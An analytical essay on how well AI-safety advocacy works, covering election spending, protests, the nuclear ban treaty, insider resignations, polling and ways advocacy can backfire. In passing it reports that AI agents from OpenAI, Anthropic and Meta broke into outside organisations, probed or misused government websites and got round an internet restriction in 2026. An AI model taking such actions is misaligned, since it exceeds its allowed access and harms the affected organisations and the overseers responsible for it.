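In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to counts NDTV Profit published before the last races had been called. These counts are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed people in safe seats who would have won anyway. Together, the two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Several of the candidates Leading the Future spent the most on in those races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her.

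A donor might reasonably support a safe candidate to gain access to her later. Testing whether that works would require comparing her later votes with those of similar members who got no money, and the new Congress has not yet voted. Public First can point to Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a major AI law in Colorado. Both won seats and have experience passing such laws. However, they might have won without Public First's help, and Democrats did well almost everywhere.

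#### Extinction, jobs or data centres

Most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first, for a Texas Republican, covered only American technology investment and competition with China. An advertisement paid for with AI money praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies (ArcaMax, 2026). A candidate who wins on drug prices has no mandate from voters on AI, though she may be grateful to the people who paid for her advertisements.

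Candidates talked about AI much more, and about data centres most of all. ynet reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this cycle. Will Lawrence won a Republican-held district in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio used unease about data centres to help defeat Republican incumbents. According to ynet, AI safety advocates succeeded by recasting their fear of extinction as concerns about jobs, child safety and data centres. That fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk scored lowest.

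Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, did raise extinction in his victory speech, saying that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could end humanity. But he used the warning to attack the industry's wealth and power, and he won easily in a good year for his party.

It is hard to tell how many votes these messages moved. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill counted the same as one afraid of losing control of AI. People also tend to call a subject important when a pollster asks about it by name. HR NEWS notes that polls before the election did not show AI among voters' top issues. South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, elected a Democrat to the Senate amid a national swing that had many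 causes.

Data centres may be an awkward issue for safety advocates to depend on, because a new member of Congress who promised to fight them can keep that promise by protecting households from higher electricity prices or giving towns a veto over construction. Neither measure would require a company to test a model before releasing it.

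## Protests, mass campaigns and public warnings by insiders

Campaigners who can't afford election advertisements can still march, block roads or, if they work in the industry they fear, resign publicly. The effects of these tactics are hard to measure because people tend to protest when opinion is already shifting. If a city holds a large march against AI and later elects a critic of AI companies, the march may have won the critic votes, or existing worry about AI may have led to both the march and the election result.

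### Estimating a protest's effect from the weather

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to separate the effect of the rallies from the effect of the opinions that produced them. Fewer people attend a rally in the rain. If two counties usually get about the same amount of rain in April, but it rained in only one of them that day, they should otherwise differ only by chance.

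The researchers compared 2,758 counties and adjusted for population, income, past votes and the usual chance of rain. Rain cut attendance by about 51%. In the House elections eighteen months later, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points higher in counties that had stayed dry on the day of the protests than in those where it had rained, although the two groups had voted much alike in 2008. In a county of 100,000 people, rain kept about 82 protesters at home and reduced the Republican vote by about 1,040, or roughly 12 votes per protester.

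The rallies seem to have worked by building a movement. Counties where the weather was dry for the rallies had more local organisers a year later and larger rallies the following April. House members from dry districts also voted more conservatively, by about one vote in the 24 that a conservative group scored in 2010.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 12 votes. Applied to the whole country, that figure implies that the rallies won the Republicans between 3.2 and 5.8 million extra votes, or about 7% to 13% of all their House votes that year, which is a lot to credit to one day. The figure also assumes that rain affected the vote only by keeping people at home, but local newspapers in wet areas ran fewer articles about the Tea Party that week, which may also have affected the vote. Madestam and colleagues give the national total only as a rough calculation, with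 similar warnings.

A storm also covers many counties at once, so neighbouring counties are not separate experiments. Gelman (2017), in *protests affect policy*, thinks the study is closer to having five or ten observations than 2,758. Madestam and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the analysis with the weather on earlier April dates, when there were no such rallies. None of those dates produced an overall effect as large. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, objects more broadly that weather may affect an outcome by routes other than the one being studied. He lists 194 possible routes from a review of 289 social science studies, and finds that plausible effects of this kind could overturn numerous published results. Rain on one day in 2009 has few obvious ways to affect a vote in late 2010 except through the rallies, so his objection applies less to the rally study than to most.

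The result is good evidence that large protests can matter. But one of the two main parties already wanted Tea Party supporters' votes and agreed with much of what they said, an advantage that most campaigners on existential risk lack. Researchers also can't repeat the method for AI, because protesters have gathered in too few cities.

### Disruptive groups and their moderate allies

People who block roads usually make themselves unpopular, but they may help more moderate groups look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. Some read that the first group held peaceful demonstrations, and others read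 that it used radical tactics, which in the animal rights experiment included blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails over delivery trucks.

| Movement | Support for the moderate group after reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The experiments used different scales, but both increases equal about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person who had read about the radical group would support the moderates more than a random person from the other condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two conditions did not differ. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group itself was 0.95 points lower than support for its peaceful version, four times the increase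 for the moderates. Radical demands, such as an end to all use of animals for food, did not raise support for the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive result, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily compare them. In real campaigns, opponents also try to link the moderates to the radicals.

A larger experiment found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French people, some of whom read about one of four protests: a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme protests lowered support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, and made people less willing to join the climate movement. They did not increase support for a moderate group. If people were divided equally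 among the four protests and a comparison group, the experiment had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the American one. The positive effect may therefore depend on the country, or on what people compare the moderates with.

Evidence from a real protest is more favourable, though less controlled. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the annual UN climate conference opened the same week, and someone who started following climate news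 because of it would have heard more about both groups.

Researchers disagree less about how disruption affects the reputation of the group responsible. In six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which disruption put people off the activists but did not measurably reduce support for climate action. Those studies had only 178 and 511 participants, too few to rule out a modest fall in support like the one in France.

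AI protesters have tried both approaches. PauseAI, founded in 2023, mostly holds legal demonstrations. In June 2025 its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to complain that the company had released a model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later about 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, making the same complaint. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. No one seems to have published a controlled study of either group. Judging by the climate evidence, Stop AI will probably lose support and could make PauseAI slightly more popular, but it would be unwise to rely on the benefit to PauseAI.

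### The nuclear ban treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in 2007, wanted a treaty that banned nuclear weapons outright, as treaties already ban landmines and cluster bombs. Its members worked with the Red Cross and with governments such as Austria's and Mexico's, which held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

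The governments that adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave up very little, since none had nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty since. Dutch campaigners collected enough signatures to force a debate in parliament, which led the Netherlands, a NATO member, to take part. The pressure did not change the government's policy, and the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty.

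Campaigners reply that a ban can work even if the nuclear-armed states don't join, by making the weapons shameful to own and harder to finance. Their best precedent is the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, which the United States never joined. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, said it would stop, citing falling orders and the political climate. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster bombs from its stocks, so the stigma did not stop the government from supplying them when it thought they were needed.

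There is some evidence that investors have moved away from makers of nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in these companies, partly because of changes in society "at an international level". Surveys by ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX show that the number of financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies fell from 338 in the 2021 survey to 260 in the one published in 2025.

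ABP made its decision six months after the vote, which fits the campaigners' claim. But Norway's state pension fund had excluded several makers of nuclear weapons more than ten years before the treaty, so an investor didn't need the treaty to do this. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors moved the opposite way, relaxing its exclusion of nuclear weapons companies for many of its sustainable funds as European governments rearmed against Russia. The shares and bonds in the 2025 survey were worth $514 billion, up from $477 billion a year earlier, although rising share prices could explain the increase.

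Even a complete boycott by European pension funds might have little effect, because other investors can buy the shares and governments pay for the weapons. ICAN itself estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $73 billion on nuclear weapons in 2019 and $100 billion in 2024, a rise of roughly 12% after adjusting for US inflation.

The treaty's effect on norms is harder to measure. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners see the treaty's influence in this wording, which is plausible because several G20 governments belong to the treaty. But Russia's threats over Ukraine had also alarmed China and India, neither of which supports the treaty. Drafts showing who proposed the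 word, and why, would help settle whether the treaty influenced it. Russia made further nuclear threats after the declaration. The campaign has won a treaty and probably influenced some investors and diplomats, but no country has yet given up a nuclear weapon because of it.

### A break-in, a letter, a resignation and an essay

For advocates worried about AI, so much happened within two months in the summer and autumn of 2026 that it is hard to say which events lawmakers and companies were responding to.

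OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part the following week. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared between OpenAI's acknowledgement and 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

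On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought present models posed relatively little risk. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to host outside evaluators, for coordination within the industry and for global cooperation.

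| Event in 2026 | What politicians did next | What companies did next | National polls on AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins, disclosed 16–30 July | Several members of Congress asked OpenAI for details, and one pushed for containment rules | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations | None of the five below |
| Employees' letter, late July | The US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue in September, perhaps partly because of it | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | None of the five |
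| Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply, 8–9 September | At least twelve members of Congress spoke or wrote within days | OpenAI asked for compulsory national rules, and Anthropic said it would keep testing its models aggressively | None before the essay |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days | OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators | Four between 16 September and 5 October |

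The order of events in the table does not show that each event caused the response beside it. The pollsters, for example, could have asked about any of the earlier events as well as the essay.

### Was the response to the resignation broader?

The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report, says the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff. It names senators who rarely press for AI rules, such as Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the committee that allocates federal money. Together with International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, it lists twelve members of Congress, including four Republicans. One of the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, asked for a special session on AI.

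The claim of breadth is probably right, but neither article counts the responses to earlier warnings. Those warnings also led to action in Congress, not just statements. Five senators sent OpenAI questions after Jan Leike, who had led safety work there, resigned in May 2024 and other former employees spoke out. That September, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from a former OpenAI employee and a former board member. In 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Two of the twelve who responded in September 2026, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, were already involved, having led the 2024 hearing.

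The September resignation cannot have started work on the bill that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore overstates the resignation's effect when it credits it with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same piece of legislation, presumably this bill.

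Other responses also had earlier origins. Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits in July. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after the resignation, but the legislature had finished its session on 31 August and must have passed the law by then. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported.

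The best evidence that the resignation itself mattered is that Cruz said on television the next day that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. That explains why he spoke about the danger that week, but not why he was writing a bill. The thread had more than 100 million views, including repeat views by the same people, which made it hard for politicians to ignore.

### Would it have happened without the break-ins?

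Coxon's warning would probably not have drawn a response on the same scale without the Hugging Face attack, because a warning that AI might escape human control is easier to believe just after some AI has escaped from a test. Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to OpenAI that week, asking about its agents rather than about Coxon. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, mentioned resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence. Coxon himself wrote that warning shots such as the attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on pacing, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

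But the break-ins had been public for more than seven weeks when Coxon resigned. If the break-ins alone had been enough to make Murray and Luna speak, they could have done so in August. The elections, then eight weeks away, gave Democrats another reason to speak. The *Washington Post* reported that Democrats had seized on Trump's resistance to regulation as a line of attack.

Two causes can also strengthen each other, which makes it misleading to ask what share of the credit each deserves. Suppose one member of Congress would have spoken that week with neither event, three with only the resignation, four with only the break-ins, and twelve with both. (All but the last figure are invented.) The resignation would then have led eight more members to speak after the break-ins, but only two more without them. That difference matters to an insider deciding when to speak, because the same resignation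 would have achieved much less in June.

An earlier resignation drew reactions from fewer lawmakers, if the Reuters report is right. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a widely read letter saying that the world was in peril. The break-ins may explain the difference, but Sharma's letter was also vaguer and accused nobody of gambling with lives.

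The causes of what companies did are even harder to separate. OpenAI called for compulsory national rules on 9 September, one day after the resignation. Reuters links this to OpenAI's fear that AI could speed up its own development and to the misbehaviour of the company's agents. A large company rarely settles such a policy in a day, so the resignation may have affected the timing more than the decision. Amodei's essay came four days after the resignation, but he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Anthropic had also recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). An August draft of the essay would show that Coxon did not prompt it, while an internal message asking for a quick reply to him would suggest that he did.

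The most costly step that autumn was OpenAI's decision, announced by 25 September, to pause training and other work on its most capable tool-using models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got round an internet restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites in the summer. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to its own systems' behaviour rather than to a resignation or an essay.

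### What had lasted by December

A climate campaigner predicted in August that the attention would fade. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that a crisis rarely brings lasting change unless a movement keeps up the pressure and someone has replacement ideas ready. After floods and hurricanes, people are shocked, then others play down the event and the news moves on. The essay finds plenty of policy ideas for AI but no broad movement.

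The prediction was partly right. Congress had passed no general AI safety law by the November elections, and the House did not hold a special session before its members went home to campaign. The White House accord is only voluntary. California's auditing law remains, but the legislature had approved it before the resignation. The dialogue with China also continued.

Attention lasted longer than predicted in the essay because the incidents continued. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had misused government websites, and Meta disclosed a break-in of its own. Protesters stood outside OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, three weeks after the resignation. AI also became an issue in the November elections, mostly through data centres. This does not show that the resignation itself had a lasting effect, since each new incident gave people another reason to worry.

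### What the polls asked

In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Hendrix (2026) collected the polls' results and wording in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Pollster and dates | What it asked about | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI in the United States is going too fast, too slow or about right | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
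| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Whether AI companies should stop, slow down, keep their present pace or speed up | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | The same choice, but with stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the United States is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
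| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

Campaigners can't use these polls to show that the summer's events changed opinion. In January, months before the break-ins, a majority already thought AI was moving too quickly, and no pollster in the table asked the same question before and after they happened. Comparisons between different pollsters conflict, with a rise of 12 points from Fox's 59% to The Economist's 71% but a fall of 4 points from Fox's figure to CBS's 55%.

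Question wording probably affects the poll results more than the date does. CBS and Quinnipiac offered similar choices about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points, well beyond their margins of error of 2.5 and 3.5 points. Quinnipiac's question includes a reason to slow down and an end point, which makes caution sound temporary and sensible. Its figure is closer to the result advocates would get for a specific proposal to test models before companies continue.

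The totals also combine support for slowing AI development with support for stopping it. Only 12% chose stopping in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, cited a poll as showing that Americans "overwhelmingly" want both. But the CBS and Quinnipiac polls suggest much stronger support for a slowdown than for a halt.

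Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that published the split. The gap was 10 points in January and between 22 and 27 points in the autumn polls. AI may have become a more partisan issue as Democrats attacked Trump for resisting regulation. The polls' questions differ too much to be sure, but campaigners who need Republican votes in the Senate should watch for this.

None of these questions measures how much people care, because respondents could call for a slowdown without giving up anything else they wanted. November's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres at least a major factor in their decision, is little better as a measure. AI was not among voters' top issues in earlier polls. Loss of control also ranks low among people's worries about AI. In a survey by Anthropic, cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, 64% were concerned about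 losing jobs and 27% about AI systems going rogue, the lowest figure for any worry on the list.

In December 1983, 18% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, and Congress still did not adopt the nuclear freeze. Advocates could poll Americans every few months on the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers, and track how many name AI. Legislators would learn more about whether voters might punish them for inaction from a steady rise in that share than from another poll in which a large majority says AI is moving too fast.

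## Checking for harm done by advocacy

Some people who take a danger seriously will want to build the technology behind it before a rival does, and a few will want to use it. A rise in the number of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem could therefore do harm, though most campaigners would count it as progress. Advocates have little reason to look for such effects, since they would have to report them to their own donors. Critics often say that AI warnings distract from present problems such as bias, but Hoes and Gilardi found little support for this in their experiments. There is better evidence for four other kinds of harm.

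### Speeding up the danger

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and asking the government to help speed up American experiments. German chemists had announced the discovery of fission early that year, and *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) traces the letter to the fear that Germany might build a bomb. Einstein and Szilard pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American work.

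According to the introduction to Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Roosevelt received the letter in mid-October and set up a committee with an initial $6,000 to spend. The museum credits the letter with establishing the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. This overstates the letter's role, because the United States committed itself to a bomb only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that one was feasible. But the letter may have saved some time, and even a little mattered because the first bomb was ready in July 1945, weeks before Japan surrendered.

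Germany never had the lead that the scientists feared. Its army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the German physicists had achieved. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he would have "never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail. Szilard's regret was more about what followed. He wrote that in 1945 the scientists stopped worrying about what Germany might do to them and began to worry about what the United States might do to other countries.

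The 1939 warning was reasonable, because a German bomb was possible and nobody could safely assume that Germany would fail to build one. It is harder to defend continuing to work just as fast after the findings at Strasbourg removed the original reason for hurrying. Joseph Rotblat, who later helped found Pugwash, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb. Almost none of his colleagues followed him. They had never agreed what news would make them stop, and by then they were close to succeeding.

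#### Did warnings about AI start a race?

Some critics think that people worried about AI have repeated this mistake. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AI, partly because Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

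The 2015 email is fairly good evidence of motive, since Altman wrote it privately before the company existed. But he was trying to recruit Musk, who already feared AI, and would have chosen arguments that Musk liked. The 2023 remark is weaker evidence because it was meant to tease a critic. Neither shows how much the warnings sped up AI. Google and Facebook were already hiring many AI researchers, and Google's staff invented the design behind today's chatbots. But Google had kept its own chatbots from the public until ChatGPT's success made its managers hurry. The warnings therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, perhaps by months or by a few years.

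The companies reply that someone would have built the technology anyway, and that it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that some safety research needs the most capable models. It also disclosed that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

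This reply is coherent, but the founders of every new company can use it, and each new company gives the others another reason to hurry. OpenAI began as an answer to Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk started a third company after falling out with OpenAI. The people who give the reply have also become rich by acting on it. To judge it, an evaluator would have to compare the risk a company adds by hastening dangerous AI with the risk it removes in other ways, and both are unknown. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by six months would then have to lower the chance by more than half a point in other ways to reduce the risk overall.

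Advocacy risks accelerating work on a hazard mainly when the hazard also offers power or profit. Rowland and Molina's warning that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, for example, did not start a race to produce more of them.

### Drawing attention to a weapon

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent a message about biological weapons to its military chief, Muhammad Atif. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", and added that the enemy kept expressing concern about how simply people could make them. The message was on two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they had come from Atif. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length.

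He may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. A photograph of him holding the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Zawahiri's message is strong evidence, because he wrote it privately just before the programme began. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda's interest began with the cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, also included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. So the American warnings probably turned an existing interest towards biological weapons.

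The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and it failed. Its first microbiologist never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The microbiologist's successor had to abandon a laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion began. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money, yet it sprayed Tokyo with a harmless strain used in vaccines. The officials who called these weapons easy to make had therefore exaggerated, and the exaggeration seems to have attracted Zawahiri's interest. As the tools become cheaper, a group that reads such a warning today may have a better chance of success.

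Officials can reply that a country can't prepare for a danger that nobody mentions, but advocates can usually tell the public that a safeguard is missing and give the details only to the people who can supply it. A month after showing the bag of sugar, Cohen announced that the armed forces would vaccinate all their troops against anthrax. He could have made the case for vaccination without telling a television audience how little anthrax it would take to empty a city.

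Defensive programmes can also add to the danger. Anthrax sent in letters killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the spores came from a US Army biodefence laboratory. After the attacks, the government paid for many more laboratories to work with anthrax and similar agents.

### Losing credibility

Carl Sagan's best-known failed forecast concerned the 1991 Gulf War. On 22 January, as the first Kuwaiti oil wells burned, he said on the television programme *Nightline* that the smoke would probably have effects like those of the volcano Tambora, which caused crop failures across Europe and North America in 1816. He said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, according to Zimmer (1992) in *Discover*. Sagan was more careful in print, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) that nobody could be certain of the cooling, but that famine was likely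 enough to affect both sides' war plans.

His argument depended on "self-lofting". Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot too high for rain to wash out. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters put out the last one in November. The soot was only about half as dark as scientists had expected. The particles also mixed with water, so rain probably removed them faster. Most of the smoke stayed below two miles, and none rose above about four. Temperatures in Kuwait sometimes fell 20°F below normal, but the Asian monsoon did not fail.

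Other scientists' predictions had been closer to what happened. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a news article in *Science* early in 1991, quoted a prediction by Michael MacCracken of the Livermore laboratory that even the worst plausible fires would cause pollution about as bad as that on a bad day at Los Angeles airport. In *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait*, Bakan and colleagues (1991) ran a simulation while the wells were still burning, which showed temperatures falling by 4°C around the Gulf and no weakening of the monsoon. Richard Turco, who had worked on the calculations with Sagan, told Zimmer that television drops the qualifications and "you get saddled with one prediction".

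The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) treated the fires as a test of nuclear winter and reported that Sagan "got burned", though it added that the result did not disprove the theory. The fires produced less than 1% of the smoke expected from a full nuclear war.

It is hard to show that the forecast itself damaged Sagan's standing. The National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination in 1992, the year after the fires. But in *Carl Sagan* (2014), a memoir of his former teacher, the astronomer David Morrison describes Sagan as already a controversial political figure by the end of the 1980s, with many enemies from the dispute over nuclear winter. The Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal in 1994. The forecast also did little to end interest in nuclear winter. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory,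 attributes the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and to a lesser extent to impractical remedies and the mixing of science with politics.

#### Does advocacy itself cost scientists trust?

Sagan was both an advocate and wrong, so his case can't show which did him more harm. John Kotcher and colleagues tested the effect of advocacy alone in 2014. As one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, they showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a specific policy. According to PsyPost (2017), only one of the six, a call for more nuclear power stations, reduced his credibility.

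With about 200 people per post, the experiment could easily have missed a fall of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Each participant also read only one post, with no opponent attacking the scientist and no failed forecast to remember. The climate scientist Simon Donner warned, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that the result was not a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

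Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 Americans and Germans for a study published in 2021. Most respondents wanted climate scientists to be more politically active, one of the researchers wrote in Scientific American. Taking sides between political parties seems riskier. In an online experiment, 3,700 Americans rated politically neutral invented academics as the most credible, and credibility fell steadily as the academics' posts became more partisan in either direction.

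These results suggest that advocates should worry less about asking for a policy than about sounding too certain or joining a political party. If a scientist correctly estimates a 30% chance of famine, no famine will occur seven times in ten, so she should state the 30% in her first sentence, where editors are least likely to cut it.

### Provoking organised opponents

Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter also threatened the case for missile defence, because a shield that let even some warheads through might not prevent a climate disaster. In 1984 a few physicists and astronomers who supported missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute. It pressed newspapers and broadcasters to "balance" criticism of the programme with favourable views, and later used the same methods against climate scientists, as Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*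 describes. If Sagan's campaign provoked the institute's founding, it did lasting harm to a different cause. But thousands of other scientists also opposed missile defence, and its supporters would probably have organised without him.

A campaign can draw opposition without having made a mistake. CFC producers formed a lobby and still lost, and AI investors began spending on elections after states had started to pass safety laws. A campaign that nobody opposes may be asking for too little. Opposition does harm when it leaves the cause weaker than before the campaign. This is most likely when the remedy threatens a rich industry or when one political party adopts the cause as its own.

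An average can hide a split between parties. In late 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for action on global warming while industry groups advertised against it. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after. National opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats shifted towards the president's view and strong Republicans did not, so the gap between them widened.

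Suppose support for a law rises from 65% to 82% in one party and falls from 55% to 42% in another of equal size. The average rises from 60% to 62%, which looks like modest progress, but the gap between the parties grows from 10 points to 40. A bill that needs votes from both parties becomes much less likely to pass.

Advocates can check whether the parties are moving apart on an issue by repeating the same poll question and reporting each party separately. They need large samples, because with 500 people from each party in each poll, chance alone can change the gap between the parties by nearly nine points. Other signs appear sooner and cost less to check. Lobbying records show when an industry hires new lobbyists on a subject. Legislators from one party may stop returning calls or take their names off a bill. Opponents may also start attacking the best-known campaigner instead of the proposal,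 which suggests that somebody else should speak for it.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

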